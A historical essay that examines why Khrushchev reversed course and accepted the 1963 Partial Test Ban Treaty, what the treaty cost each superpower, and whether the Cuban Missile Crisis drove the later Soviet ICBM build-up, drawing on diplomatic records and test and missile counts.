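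The speech of 2 July is therefore the first firm evidence of the change, though Khrushchev may have decided earlier. Spaak still found him vague on 8 July. Khrushchev "appeared to think" that a partial ban was possible, and Spaak had the impression that he might accept more than three black boxes to police a ban on underground tests.

A week later, Harriman reported in *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16* that Khrushchev said "right away" that he would not accept a single inspection and that arguing about the number was pointless. Khrushchev would still sign a comprehensive ban with black boxes and no inspectors, but if the West refused, he was ready to sign the partial ban.

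### What observers guessed in 1963

Duncan Wilson, a Foreign Office official who sat in on the 15 July meeting, thought the Soviet motive was equal parts worry about China, a wish to save money and a "real desire for relaxation of East-West tension". He spent 28 July, a few days after the initialling, with an American colleague, and *Memorandum from Barnett to Sullivan, July 30* records his view.

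Wilson had watched the Soviet negotiators, so he is a good witness to what they emphasised. However, Barnett names no Soviet source for the division, and the equal parts are a figure of speech. Both men were also likely to notice China, because at Harvard, where they met, Wilson studied mainly the Chinese economy and Barnett studied Chinese military and nuclear questions. It is also unclear from the formula which of the reasons for wanting a treaty were new.

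Other observers guessed differently. The Press (1963) quoted a newspaper's view that Khrushchev might have to sound more militant in public to satisfy the Chinese while he looked for an understanding in private. In December the Turkish foreign minister, Feridun Cemal Erkin, told his allies that Moscow's positions were at a standstill because of its weakness in nuclear striking power, according to NATO's *Verbatim Record of the Meeting of the Council* (1963). Harriman, who knew Khrushchev better than most, had been gloomy less than three weeks before the East Berlin speech. These guesses suggest motives to test, but they are poor evidence of how much each motive mattered.

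### Motives that were already present

On 25 July 1962, shortly before the refusal, Khrushchev talked for almost two hours with Thompson, the U.S. ambassador, who was about to leave Moscow. The National Security Archive's *Minutes of the Conversation between N. S. Khrushchev and U.S. Ambassador* (1962) gives the Soviet version and shows what Khrushchev was thinking at the time. Comparing it with the records of July 1963 can show whether each motive was present in the summer of 1962 and whether it was weaker then. A motive that was just as strong when he refused cannot alone explain why he later agreed.

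The secrecy explanation fails this test. Khrushchev told Thompson that his government took its state secrets very seriously and was "pushing back" against attempts to break through them. The American account of the day's talks, published by the Office of the Historian, mentions his "many references to U-2". He did have a weakness to hide, since by Wettig's figures the Soviet Union had 42 long-range missiles in October 1962 and the United States had 230. But American satellites had already revealed that imbalance in 1961, so inspectors would not have been the first to expose it.

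In July 1963 Khrushchev still distrusted American assurances about espionage. He told Harriman that believing them was like trusting a cat that promised to eat only mice and leave the bacon alone. When Harriman suggested keeping a man in the room, Khrushchev replied that the cat would eat the bacon as soon as the man turned his head.

In the same meeting Khrushchev offered to let Western observers watch railway junctions, airfields, ports and main roads for signs of a surprise attack, in return for Soviet observers in the West. He refused when Harriman asked about missile bases. *The Soviet Position on Arms Control and Disarmament* (Clemens and Griffiths 1965) traces the idea of fixed posts to a Soviet plan of May 1955, in which Moscow also argued that governments could not yet open facilities basic to their security. Khrushchev had long objected to inspectors who could travel. That objection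 explains why he preferred a partial ban to a comprehensive one, but not why he reversed his position, because the partial draft of August 1962 required no inspectors either.

The economic motive is harder to judge. In July 1962 Khrushchev said that Soviet planners had allowed for the arms race in their Twenty-Year Plan, and that savings from disarmament could shorten the plan by about five years. By July 1963 he had specific projects. He told Harriman that he would put 5.8 billion roubles into fertiliser factories, since Soviet farms used 70 kilograms per hectare and American farms 227. Another ten billion or so would go to plastics and artificial fibres, so that he could halve the price of clothing. He proposed freezing military budgets at their 1963 level. He also gave Spaak a long account of Soviet farming problems, and Spaak came away thinking that Khrushchev was mainly preoccupied with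 domestic affairs.

The pressure on the budget may well have grown, but the treaty did little to relieve it. Khrushchev said that he was going to cut spending on missiles "even in absence of any agreement", because the country had enough of them, and that both sides could go on producing nuclear weapons after a test ban. He may have hoped that better relations would help him resist his generals, who had asked that same day for the money saved on missiles to go to other arms. This is a reasonable inference, but he did not say so. His figures also call for some caution, because he described the economy as excellent and talked of one day offering grain to the United States, but within months a bad harvest forced him to buy grain abroad.

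### Finished tests and a failed alternative

By July 1963 Soviet testing plans had changed. In July 1962 Khrushchev had told Thompson that Soviet tests would begin around 5 or 6 August and that he believed an agreement would be possible "this year". That series was still under way when Kuznetsov rejected the partial draft. In July 1963 Khrushchev told Harriman that the Soviet Union had carried out a "sufficient number of tests" and that it was hardly necessary to continue.

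The Soviet minutes thus support the suspicion of Jacobson and Stein, who wrote without access to them, that the refusal of August 1962 was partly about timing. They also show that Khrushchev was thinking of an agreement before the missile crisis. But the Soviet test series ended in December 1962, and he waited another six months to drop his demand for a pause in underground tests. American officials expected another round of Soviet atmospheric tests in 1963, when their own laboratories would not be ready until the summer of 1964. According to the Office of the Historian's memorandum, that was one reason Kennedy promised in June 1963 not to resume atmospheric tests first.

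The failed bargaining over a comprehensive ban in the winter of 1962–63 helps explain the delay. In August 1962 Khrushchev had not yet offered black boxes or renewed his old offer of a few inspections. By June 1963 the West had rejected both offers as inadequate. He had no reason to think another offer would do better, and a partial ban was the most he could get without conceding more on inspections.

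Khrushchev also gave this reason in public, in East Berlin, where he presented the partial ban as what remained once the West had blocked the full one. He had an obvious interest in blaming the West, and he could have drawn the same conclusion in August 1962, when Western governments were already demanding inspectors. Still, only this explanation accounts for both of his moves on 15 July. If he had simply wanted better relations, he would not have begun by withdrawing his offer of inspections, but he would have had no further use for that offer if he had given up on the comprehensive ban.

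### Fear and failure after Cuba

The missile crisis could have affected Khrushchev by frightening him or by leaving him with a failure to make good.

Khrushchev's language about nuclear war was much the same before and after the Cuban Missile Crisis. In July 1962 he told Thompson that hundreds of millions might die and that Europe would become a "death zone". He was then preparing to put missiles in Cuba, so he was willing to take risks even while talking this way. In July 1963 he told Harriman that in a nuclear war robber and robbed would both be annihilated. Historians who have worked with Soviet records, including Aleksandr Fursenko, Timothy Naftali and Vladislav Zubok, generally see Cuba as the end of his nuclear brinkmanship. Wenger and Suri (2000), in *The Nuclear Revolution, Social Dissent, and the Evolution of Détente*, find that neither side was seriously willing to risk nuclear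 war after October 1962, though they doubt that the nuclear stalemate alone produced the détente of 1963.

Khrushchev kept taking smaller risks after the crisis. According to Wettig, from February to the end of March 1963 Soviet authorities repeatedly declared the air corridors to West Berlin closed and staged near-collisions there. In July Khrushchev told Spaak that even incidents in Berlin "could not lead" to a nuclear war. The remark suggests that the missile crisis had not left him with a lasting fear of nuclear war, although he may have been trying to reassure his guest.

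Khrushchev seems not to have raised the missile crisis in the July 1963 talks, where one would most expect it to come up. Harriman's twenty-page report of the 15 July meeting does not mention it, and according to the CIA Khrushchev apparently did not discuss it with Spaak. His letter to Kennedy of 26 July, reproduced in HistoryCentral's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union* (1963), does not name it either. The closest he came was to remind Kennedy of an earlier willingness to ease tension between NATO and the Warsaw Pact, which may refer to Kennedy's message of 27 October. Khrushchev had good reason not to dwell on a retreat, so his silence does not prove that he had stopped thinking about the crisis.

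Khrushchev's own opinion of the treaty is harder to reconcile with the argument that he accepted it out of fear. He told Harriman that a test ban would not stop the arms race or rule out war, and "would only satisfy public opinion" that the air would get no dirtier. He was pressing for a non-aggression pact at the time, so he had a motive to belittle the test ban. But he and Harriman also agreed that the hotline was not a big step, even though it was the one agreement that addressed a crisis like Cuba.

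Khrushchev's failure in Cuba is a stronger explanation. Wettig argues that he sent the missiles there chiefly to force the Western powers out of Berlin, and that he expected to have them in place by mid-November 1962. If so, he refused the partial ban when he expected to be bargaining from strength soon. Instead, in November the missiles were gone from Cuba, the Western powers were still in Berlin, and Fidel Castro was accusing him of betrayal. Wettig argues that Khrushchev then stopped insisting on a German settlement before any other agreement with the West, and that this made the test ban treaty possible.

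The records of the two summers partly support Wettig's argument. In July 1962 Khrushchev spent much of his conversation with Thompson on Berlin and said that a German peace treaty would have a positive effect on the test ban talks. On 15 July 1963 he included the German treaty in his opening list of subjects, then said he was not raising it. But saying that a treaty would help the talks is weaker than making it a condition for them. Kuznetsov's objections in August 1962 were about underground tests, and Khrushchev was writing to Kennedy about black boxes in September, while the missiles were on their way to Cuba. Wettig's argument better explains why an agreement became easier than why Khrushchev made the particular concession of July 1963.

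Failure in Cuba also made it more important for Khrushchev to show that peaceful coexistence worked. In August 1962 he could still expect a triumph in Cuba. By December his associate Zhukov was telling Norman Cousins that Khrushchev needed results from his policy. By July 1963 the quarrel with China was public, and he had to defend the policy against other communists as well. In his letter of 26 July he called the treaty "a good beginning" and hoped for "a situation of relaxation of tension". This need for results, which came more from his defeat than from fear, is the best argument that the crisis contributed to his reversal.

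A tactical change would have been enough for Khrushchev to accept the treaty, and sources disagree about whether his fundamental beliefs had also changed. *Back from the Brink* (Weil 2011), an undergraduate thesis that compares his policy year by year from 1955 to 1963, concludes that Cuba was a "formative event" that led him to revise his beliefs and not merely his methods. Wettig thinks the change was tactical, and that Khrushchev kept his aims in Berlin while he waited for the balance of power to improve.

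The table applies the test to each motive.

| Motive | August 1962 | July 1963 | Stronger by 1963? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of nuclear war | Present in what he said, though he was sending missiles to Cuba | Same language, fewer risks | Probably |
| Money for farms and consumers | Present as a general hope | Present, with definite plans | Somewhat |
| Keeping inspectors out | Strong | Strong | No |
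| Tests completed | Series just beginning | Series over since December | Yes |
| No comprehensive ban on Soviet terms | Black boxes not yet offered; old offer of inspections withdrawn | Both offered and refused | Yes |
| Showing that coexistence paid | He expected a success in Cuba and Berlin | He had a retreat to live down | Yes |
| The quarrel with China | Serious, but mostly behind closed doors | Open, with reconciliation unlikely | Yes |

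Four of Khrushchev's motives for accepting the treaty had clearly grown since August 1962, but only one, the need for a success, came largely from the Cuban crisis. The end of the test series had nothing to do with the crisis. The bargaining over inspections had begun before Kennedy discovered the missiles, though the crisis may have prompted Khrushchev's best offer. The quarrel with China was also older than the crisis, which made it more bitter. Duncan Wilson's formula seems weakest on savings, since the treaty provided hardly any, and it omits both the finished tests and the failed inspection talks.

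### What the Soviet records leave out

Nobody can rank the four explanations with confidence, because the Soviet evidence is thinnest on how the leadership made the decision. *Khrushchev's Cold War* (2006), by Fursenko and Naftali, draws on Malin's notes of leadership meetings, which often reduce a speech to a few phrases. The records of Khrushchev's talks with foreigners are fuller, but they show what he wanted a visitor to hear. One of these, the Wilson Center's *Record of a Conversation Between N. S. Khrushchev with J. McCloy* (1961), contributed by Radchenko, covers a discussion of testing and the German treaty with an American envoy a month before Soviet tests resumed.

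The records of Khrushchev's conversations are not verbatim. Wettig explains that interpreters usually wrote them up afterwards from notes, and that Khrushchev or an aide checked only the most important. The Wilson Center's *Reception of UN General Secretary U Thant* (1963), which records a conversation on the day of the signing, carries a handwritten remark that Khrushchev had not reviewed it. His memoirs have a different weakness, because he dictated them after his colleagues had removed him from power, when he was cut off from official life and anxious to defend his record.

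None of these sources records Khrushchev or a colleague explaining why they could now drop the demand for a pause in underground tests, or shows him telling another Soviet leader that China or the memory of Cuba required a test ban. In 2016 Wettig reported that the essential Russian documents on the missile crisis were still closed. He found that the gap was only partly filled by the private papers of Anastas Mikoyan, Khrushchev's envoy to Castro, which deal mainly with the quarrel with Cuba that followed the crisis. The most useful missing record would be from the weeks before 2 July 1963, when Khrushchev decided what to say in East Berlin.

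## Whether the treaty cost either superpower much

The more Khrushchev and Kennedy gave up by signing the treaty, the stronger their reasons for signing must have been. If they gave up little, modest reasons could have been enough. The treaty would then be weak evidence that a crisis makes rivals accept real limits on their weapons, even if the Cuban crisis supplied those reasons.

### Testing before and after

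The best argument that the superpowers gave up little under the treaty is that both went on testing. The table shows the number of tests each year. The figures come from the Acronym Institute's *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 16 July 1945* (1997), which reproduces them from the Swedish research institute SIPRI. The columns for tests in the air include underwater tests, two in 1958 and one each in 1961 and 1962. "Others" are Britain, France and China.

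| Year | US, air | US, underground | Soviet, air | Soviet, underground | Others, air | Others, underground |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 62 | 15 | 34 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 1959 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1960 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 1961 | 0 | 10 | 58 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1962 | 39 | 57 | 78 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 1963 | 4 | 43 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 1964 | 0 | 45 | 0 | 9 | 1 | 5 |
| 1965 | 0 | 38 | 0 | 14 | 1 | 5 |
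| 1966 | 0 | 48 | 0 | 18 | 9 | 1 |
| 1967 | 0 | 42 | 0 | 17 | 5 | 0 |
| 1968 | 0 | 56 | 0 | 17 | 6 | 0 |
| 1969 | 0 | 46 | 0 | 19 | 1 | 1 |
| 1970 | 0 | 39 | 0 | 16 | 9 | 0 |

The treaty did not reduce the pace of testing below its level before the moratorium. The United States averaged 36 tests a year from 1955 to 1958 and 45 from 1964 to 1970, while the Soviet Union averaged 16 in both periods. Testing after the treaty was much slower than in the rush of 1961 and 1962, but about two-thirds of all the tests the two countries ever held came after 1963.

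By the time they signed the treaty in August 1963, both superpowers had stopped testing in the air. The Soviet series ended in December 1962 and the American one in November. The United States conducted four tests in the air in 1963, but these were joint experiments with Britain on storing and transporting weapons, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *United States Nuclear Tests* (2015). The United States was already testing mostly underground, where it conducted 57 of its 96 tests in 1962. By signing, the two governments gave up the right to begin another series in the air.

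However, the treaty did end tests of the very largest bombs, a change that counting tests hides. *Exposures to the public from man-made sources of radiation*, a survey by a United Nations scientific committee, puts the combined force of all atmospheric tests at 440 megatons, nearly two-thirds of it from 25 explosions. Nobody could contain a 50-megaton blast underground, and the largest American underground test, in Alaska in 1971, was smaller than five megatons.

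The other terms placed little burden on either superpower. Neither government had to admit inspectors, and either could withdraw on three months' notice. The CIA pointed out that the exemption for underground tests even weakened the motive to cheat, since a government that wanted a small secret test under water could more easily hold a legal one underground.

Withdrawing from the treaty might have been harder in practice than its terms suggested. In July 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff warned that American experts would first have to agree that a violation had occurred, and that Washington would then have to prove it to the rest of the world. As an example, they cited the American reaction to evidence of Soviet atmospheric tests that June. SIPRI counts no Soviet tests in 1963, so the evidence was either mistaken or too weak for the tests to be included.

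Kennedy won the Chiefs' support, and through it the Senate's consent, by promising vigorous underground testing and more money for the weapons laboratories, as Kimball and Boese describe. He also agreed to keep the country ready to resume atmospheric tests. Burr and Montford report that the ships, aircraft, laboratories and staff for this cost between $1.6 billion and $3 billion before Congress ended the programme in 1993. This was a real expense, but the treaty did not require it, and the money went to more weapons work.

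### What the Joint Chiefs feared losing

The objections of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are the main evidence that the treaty was a major sacrifice for the United States. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1963) told McNamara that the proposed test ban would not be in the national interest. They thought the Soviet Union had a substantial lead in very large weapons, having exploded one of about 58 megatons and tested 34 high-yield devices in its last series alone. They also thought it knew more than the United States about the effects of high-altitude explosions.

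But they were attacking the comprehensive treaty. They complained mainly that the Soviet Union could secretly hold small underground tests that Western instruments would miss. It could then develop new tactical weapons, and warheads for shooting down missiles, while the United States complied and made no such advances. A treaty that let both sides test underground removed that danger. Only their worries about very large weapons and high-altitude testing also applied to the partial ban.

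The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara, July 16* (1963) lists what the United States would be unable to test under the partial ban: weapons of 10 to 100 megatons, the effect of nearby explosions on missile silos, the ability of American warheads to get through Soviet defences, and the best designs for an American missile defence. The Chiefs expected the Soviet Union to lose less, because it had probably learned some of this already. They concluded that the treaty would be "militarily disadvantageous", though they could not say by how much, and that only overriding non-military reasons could justify it.

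The loss for missile defence was the most technical of these, and probably the most serious. Designers planned to destroy incoming warheads with nuclear explosions high above the ground. They needed to know from how far away an explosion would disable a warhead, and how badly it would blind the defender's own radar (blackout). Underground tests cannot reproduce the upper atmosphere. According to the CIA's *DCI Briefing to Joint Chiefs of Staff* (1963), delivered on 30 July, the United States had held ten tests above 100,000 feet and the Soviet Union six, and neither had all the data it wanted. Both would have to build in a wide margin for error, which would make any defence more expensive.

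The ban on atmospheric tests did not prevent either side from building a missile defence. By 12 August the Joint Chiefs had accepted that the American system did not depend on such tests. Work on anti-missile weapons continued under the treaty, and in the large Alaskan test of 1971 the United States tested the warhead for Spartan, one of its anti-missile missiles. The treaty may have made missile defences worse, but nobody could measure by how much without holding the forbidden tests.

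The very large weapons mattered less than their size suggests. The CIA estimated that the Soviet Union could build a 100-megaton bomb but had no missile to carry it to the United States. It also calculated that a 1.2-megaton warhead could severely damage the silo of a Minuteman, the main American land-based missile, from up to 0.43 miles away, and a 100-megaton warhead from up to 1.9 miles. An explosion 83 times as powerful would reach only about four times as far. Improving a missile's accuracy brought larger gains and required no nuclear tests.

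The Joint Chiefs of Staff said in their *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, August 12* that they had not previously thought it important to acquire weapons in the range the treaty would deny them. In 1964 they advised against developing a high-yield warhead for existing missiles.

In the August statement they supported the treaty. They still listed military disadvantages but judged them "not so serious as to render it unacceptable". They accepted these disadvantages for political reasons, since the treaty might divide Moscow further from Beijing and slow the spread of nuclear weapons. Their most serious remaining worry was "a euphoria in the West" that would make allies unwilling to pay for defence. This fear concerned how Western voters would react to better relations and had little to do with losing particular tests.

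The Chiefs' change of tone was partly political. Kennedy had told their chairman, General Maxwell Taylor, on 9 July that the ban was to America's advantage and that the matter was settled. By August the treaty was signed, and the Chiefs wanted concessions in return for endorsing it. But the technical judgments in the two papers are much alike. Senators heard a similar opinion from others. According to a speech in the Senate debate, printed in *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963), every committee witness but one believed the United States was ahead in nuclear weapons.

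### What Moscow gave up

The treaty required a bigger change from the Soviet Union than from the United States. By the end of 1962, the Soviet Union had conducted 219 tests in the air or under water and only two underground, while the United States had conducted 89 underground. The treaty banned testing in the environments where Soviet scientists had nearly all their experience, but still allowed it underground, the environment the Americans knew best. The Soviet Union did not test again until 1964, when it conducted nine tests to the Americans' 45.

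The Soviet Union was also behind in small weapons, which were the easiest to develop underground. In the CIA's comparison of 600-pound warheads, the American design produced two kilotons per pound and the Soviet one 0.65. The agency had detected no lighter Soviet hydrogen bomb. Soviet battlefield weapons were generally larger, heavier and harder to move. The CIA's estimates of small Soviet tests could be wrong by 40 percent or more, but the figures suggest that Kuznetsov's August 1962 complaint about American freedom to test underground was sound.

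The CIA expected the Soviet Union to erase the American lead in small weapons after years of underground testing. It also thought Soviet designers could develop megaton warheads from tests of around 200 kilotons, as the Americans had done for Minuteman. The United States had no similar way to catch up in very large weapons. On these estimates, the treaty favoured Washington at first and may have favoured Moscow later. The Chiefs took some comfort in the expense of catching up in small weapons, which would burden a Soviet economy that was "already under heavy strain".

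The treaty also hurt Khrushchev politically among communist parties, since it deepened the quarrel with China. The American Chiefs judged that the damage to the communist alliance helped the United States enough to offset its technical losses, and that damage presumably hurt Moscow.

By July 1963, though, Khrushchev had little goodwill left to lose in Beijing, and his government expected to use the treaty against the Chinese. Burr and Montford cite an American report of a conversation at a Polish embassy reception, in which Gromyko's wife described the ban as a way to "call [Beijing] to account" when China held its first test. A remark at a reception is weak evidence, but it fits how Moscow used the treaty that summer. The treaty probably did hurt Khrushchev politically, but not so much that he needed a powerful motive to accept it.

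The treaty permanently ended some experiments, made others more expensive and forced the Soviet Union to learn a new way of testing. But neither country had to dismantle a weapon, cancel a missile or stop designing warheads. The treaty required little of them compared with the disarmament measures governments had discussed for years.

### The comprehensive ban that failed in the same months

A comprehensive ban, which the two governments were negotiating from January to July 1963, would have meant giving up much more than the limited treaty did. The crisis preceded both proposals, so comparing them gives some idea of how much effect it could have.

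| | Partial test ban | Comprehensive test ban |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons development | Continues underground | Stops, except for undetected cheating |
| Foreign inspectors | None | Several visits a year |
| Joint Chiefs in 1963 | Accept it in August, with conditions | Oppose it from February to June |
| US Senate | Approves it by 80 votes to 19 | Ten votes short in a private survey |
| Khrushchev on 15 July 1963 | Ready to sign | Ready only if there are no inspectors |
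| Result | In force from October 1963 | No treaty until 1996, and the Senate has not approved it |

The Joint Chiefs of Staff firmly opposed the comprehensive version throughout. In February they said that nobody had shown the control system could catch an evader, and that below the limit of detection the treaty would amount to "an unpoliced moratorium". They also disliked a clause that would have kept the United States from withdrawing for three years. In April, according to the notes to McCone's *Memorandum for the Record* (1963), Taylor told senior officials that the Chiefs wanted any treaty to allow underground tests too small to detect. McNamara disagreed, arguing at the time that the country ran a greater risk without a treaty than with one.

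The comparison suggests that the crisis had only a limited effect. Kennedy and Khrushchev discussed the comprehensive ban while the crisis was still fresh in their memories, but the two sides still could not agree on inspections, and the negotiators completed the version that needed none. If the crisis had changed how much risk the leaders would accept to restrain the arms race, the change should have been most visible in the harder treaty.

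Supporters of the catalyst account can answer that a partial ban would have required almost as little sacrifice in September 1961 and August 1962, when Moscow refused it, so something more was needed to bring about agreement. That is a good reply, and the crisis may have supplied the push. But a ban also required less sacrifice by 1963, because Moscow had finished the test series that a treaty in August 1962 would have cut short. Comparing the two treaties cannot separate the effect of that change from the effect of the crisis.

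The comparison also cannot show which part of the comprehensive ban was the obstacle, because the two versions differed in more than inspections. A comprehensive ban would have stopped the underground testing that the American laboratories depended on. The Chiefs said they had no objection in principle to an enforceable ban, but they valued that testing highly, and better inspections might not have persuaded them. Burr and Montford doubt that a compromise on the number of inspections would have been enough, since other disputes over verification remained.

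The Soviet Union continued to object to inspectors after Khrushchev. In 1988, more than 25 years after the missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union tried out verification measurements in a joint experiment, on one underground test in Nevada and another at the Soviet site of Semipalatinsk, according to the Department of Energy.

The crisis may have influenced the talks on a comprehensive ban even though they failed. It may have prompted Khrushchev's offer of inspections in the last weeks of 1962, which was not enough to close the gap between the two sides. An influence too small to produce a comprehensive ban could still have been enough to bring about the limited treaty, which required smaller concessions.

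## Whether the crisis also drove the Soviet missile build-up

The Soviet Union had only a few dozen intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) in October 1962, but by about 1970 it had at least as many as the United States. This build-up contrasts with the restraint that, according to the catalyst account, both governments learned from the crisis. Many writers trace the build-up to the crisis too, arguing that Soviet leaders blamed their retreat on their own weakness and decided never to negotiate from inferiority again.

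Viktor Yesin, who served in Cuba as a young missile officer and later became chief of staff of the Strategic Missile Forces, saw the crisis as a lesson in restraint. In *The Cuban Missile Crisis*, Yesin (2013) draws four lessons, none of them about catching up with the Americans. He writes that leaders on both sides realised nobody could win a nuclear war, and he credits that realisation with the hotline and two later agreements on preventing nuclear war, signed in 1971 and 1973.

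Kahan and Long (1972) argue in *The Cuban Missile Crisis* that the danger of October 1962 led to a détente and to rapid progress on the test ban, but also left Moscow with "an even greater desire to achieve parity in nuclear weapons".

### How many missiles each side had

The figures for 1962 are the best documented. Norris (2012), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis*, takes his Soviet total of 42 ICBMs from a historian of the Soviet rocket forces. Thirty-six were R-16s, and the other six were older R-7s. Two of the R-7s were reserve missiles meant for space launches, and crews fuelled and armed them during the crisis. The American total changed from day to day with maintenance and supplies of liquid oxygen, and peaked at 182 on 3 November.

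| Date | Soviet ICBMs | American ICBMs | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| October–November 1962 | 42 | 182 at the peak | Norris, counting missiles ready for use |
| Late 1964 | About 200 | About 800 | Kahan and Long; the American figure follows from their ratio of four to one |
| 1967 | 730 | 1,054 | Kahan and Long for the Soviet figure; the American one is the level at which Washington stopped building |
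| 1970 | About 1,300 | 1,054 | A rounded Western estimate for the Soviet side |

Other counts for 1962 differ. Raymond Garthoff, who advised the State Department on Soviet affairs during the crisis, gave 229 American launchers and 44 Soviet ones. According to the Arms Control Association's *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later*, American intelligence at the time estimated that the Soviet Union had about 75 ICBMs, when the real number was probably between 20 and 44. The Soviet figures for 1964 and 1967 come from a 1972 article, written long before any Soviet records were open. They could also be wrong, but the rise is much too steep to be a counting error.

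The counts of submarine missiles disagree more. For 1962, Garthoff gave 144 American launchers and 97 Soviet ones. Norris counts 112 American missiles on alert, aboard seven Polaris submarines, and no Soviet missiles. The counts probably differ because Norris was listing weapons that could reach the other country, and Soviet submarine missiles of the time had short ranges. The American fleet reached its full size of 656 missiles in 1967. Kahan and Long report that by 1968 the Soviet Union had begun to deploy submarines comparable to Polaris, so it caught up on land well before it did at sea.

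### What Kuznetsov told McCloy

The best-known evidence that Moscow drew a lesson about its inferiority is a remark by Vasily Kuznetsov, the diplomat who had rejected the Western test ban drafts in August 1962. During talks that November with the American envoy John McCloy over the removal of Soviet Il-28 bombers from Cuba, he supposedly said, "You Americans will never be able to do this to us again!"

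Peter Rodman, a former White House official, quotes the sentence in *The Missiles of October*, a Commentary essay for the twentieth anniversary of the crisis, but gives no source. He calls the remark "famous", so it must have been in circulation before 1982, but that does not help trace it to anyone who was present.

Other versions are worded differently. The Moscow Times' *Close Shots* quotes an unnamed colleague of Khrushchev telling an unnamed American official that "you will never get away with it again". The same passage wrongly says that Khrushchev's colleagues removed him one year after the crisis rather than two, so it is not a careful account.

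Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who defected in 1978, recalls Kuznetsov saying something similar to his own side. In his memoir, excerpted in Time as *Breaking with Moscow*, he writes that the usually calm Kuznetsov declared that Moscow would "never tolerate such humiliation as we suffered in the missile crisis". He adds that for years afterwards, whenever anyone objected to building more missiles, somebody would answer, "Remember Cuba?" Shevchenko is a better witness than Rodman because he knew Kuznetsov and worked in the Soviet foreign service. But the remark to McCloy was already well known when Shevchenko published his memoir, and it could have influenced his memory.

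The best confirmation of the remark would be a note by McCloy or a Soviet record of the talks. According to the Wilson Center, Kuznetsov reported to Moscow on his negotiations with McCloy, but he might have left out an angry aside. He very probably said something of the kind, though the exact wording is unreliable. Even an accurate quotation would show only how one diplomat felt, and Kuznetsov did not decide how many missiles the Soviet Union built.

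### When Moscow ordered the missiles

Three programmes supplied most of the later Soviet missile force. The R-36, which NATO called the SS-9, was a very large ICBM. The UR-100, or SS-11, was a lighter ICBM that Soviet factories could mass-produce. The R-27 was built for submarines resembling the American Polaris boats.

By the usual dating, the Soviet government ordered the development of the R-36 and the R-27 in April 1962, six months before the crisis, so the crisis cannot have started those programmes. The government approved the UR-100 in March 1963, five months after the crisis. The crisis could have prompted this programme, which provided most of the additional ICBMs. But the UR-100 was also an obvious answer to Minuteman, the light missile that the United States was already building by the hundred, so Soviet designers had reason to propose it even without the crisis.

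Developing a missile is much cheaper than deploying hundreds of them, so the decision to deploy matters more. Kahan and Long write that after the crisis Khrushchev sped up deployment of the older R-16 and pressed ahead with research on the new missiles, a missile submarine and a defence system for Moscow. But he refused to pay for the huge deployment that many of his colleagues wanted. They date the decision to approve that deployment to early 1965, under his successors, Leonid Brezhnev and Alexei Kosygin, though they warn that it is hard to separate Khrushchev's decisions from later ones.

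The largest step in the build-up came more than two years after the crisis, while the test ban treaty came only nine months after it. Timing is therefore weaker evidence that the crisis drove the build-up than that it produced the treaty. In July 1963 Khrushchev told Harriman that he was going to cut missile spending. He may have been hiding his plans, but his refusal to fund the larger programme suggests that he meant at least part of what he said, and that the crisis had not convinced him he needed hundreds more missiles at once.

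### The American build-up

The American build-up gave the Soviet Union a strong reason to build more missiles even before the crisis. Morgan notes that the Minuteman and Polaris programmes were already under way when Soviet successes in space brought them more money. In 1961 Kennedy tripled the rate at which the United States built Polaris submarines and doubled its capacity to produce Minutemen, because he feared that Moscow was ahead. He kept to the plan when better intelligence showed that the Soviet Union was far behind. McNamara later explained this as a hedge against a rapid Soviet expansion.

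American officials also made sure Moscow knew about the imbalance. Roswell Gilpatric, McNamara's deputy, described American superiority in a speech in late 1961, and the Soviet defence minister accused Washington of preparing a surprise attack. In June 1962 McNamara announced that in a nuclear war the United States would aim at military targets rather than cities. He presented this as a way to limit the killing, but to Moscow it looked more like a plan to strike first, since missiles aimed at Soviet launch sites are useful only if they arrive before the Soviet missiles are launched. The Soviet Union had so few ICBMs, most of them unprotected, that it could not be sure enough would survive an attack, and the Arms Control Association points out that the continuing American build-up was making the Soviet position worse.

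The Soviet shortage of ICBMs probably helped cause the crisis itself. Many Soviet officials privately conceded to Garthoff that the missiles in Cuba were mainly meant to make up for that shortage. Yesin disagrees and puts the defence of Cuba first, though he also says that Khrushchev wanted Americans to feel the fear that Soviet citizens felt about missiles in Turkey. If Garthoff's sources were right, the shortage helped cause both the crisis and the build-up, so the build-up could have followed the crisis without resulting from it.

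The crisis did take away a cheaper alternative to building long-range missiles. The Soviet Union already had hundreds of medium-range missiles facing Western Europe, and in May 1962 Khrushchev hoped that moving a few dozen to Cuba would let him threaten American cities quickly and at low cost. Once Kennedy had forced them out, the only way to close the gap with the United States was to build long-range missiles at home. Kahan and Long think Khrushchev had to draw that conclusion. This is the most convincing link between the crisis and the build-up.

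Those who think the crisis drove the build-up often add that Soviet leaders had seen how nuclear inferiority hurt them. According to Norris, General Anatoly Gribkov recalled that Khrushchev and his military advisers knew the Americans had about 17 times as many strategic weapons. Norris thinks that ratio is a little high and counts about 3,500 American warheads and 300 Soviet ones. Historians still disagree about whether this advantage decided the outcome of the crisis. Bundy said afterward that American conventional forces in the Caribbean mattered more. Preble and Ruiz (2026) argue in *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter* that leaders in nuclear crises have found superiority irrelevant at best and dangerous at worst.

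But Soviet policy depended on what Soviet leaders believed had happened. Communist critics of Khrushchev's retreat called imperialism a paper tiger, and he replied in a speech in December 1962 that the tiger had "atomic teeth". According to Rodman, Khrushchev also said in his memoirs that Cuba had shown him how important long-range missiles were. Neither statement records a decision. In the speech he was justifying a withdrawal, and he dictated the memoirs after his successors had begun the build-up.

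### Khrushchev's removal

Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in October 1964, and the decision to deploy missiles in large numbers came within months. His removal is a better explanation for the timing than the crisis. He had wanted to keep money for farms and consumers. Shevchenko says that the military had never liked improvised solutions like Cuba and had wanted long-term programmes to match and later exceed American strength. Brezhnev and Kosygin were willing to pay for such programmes.

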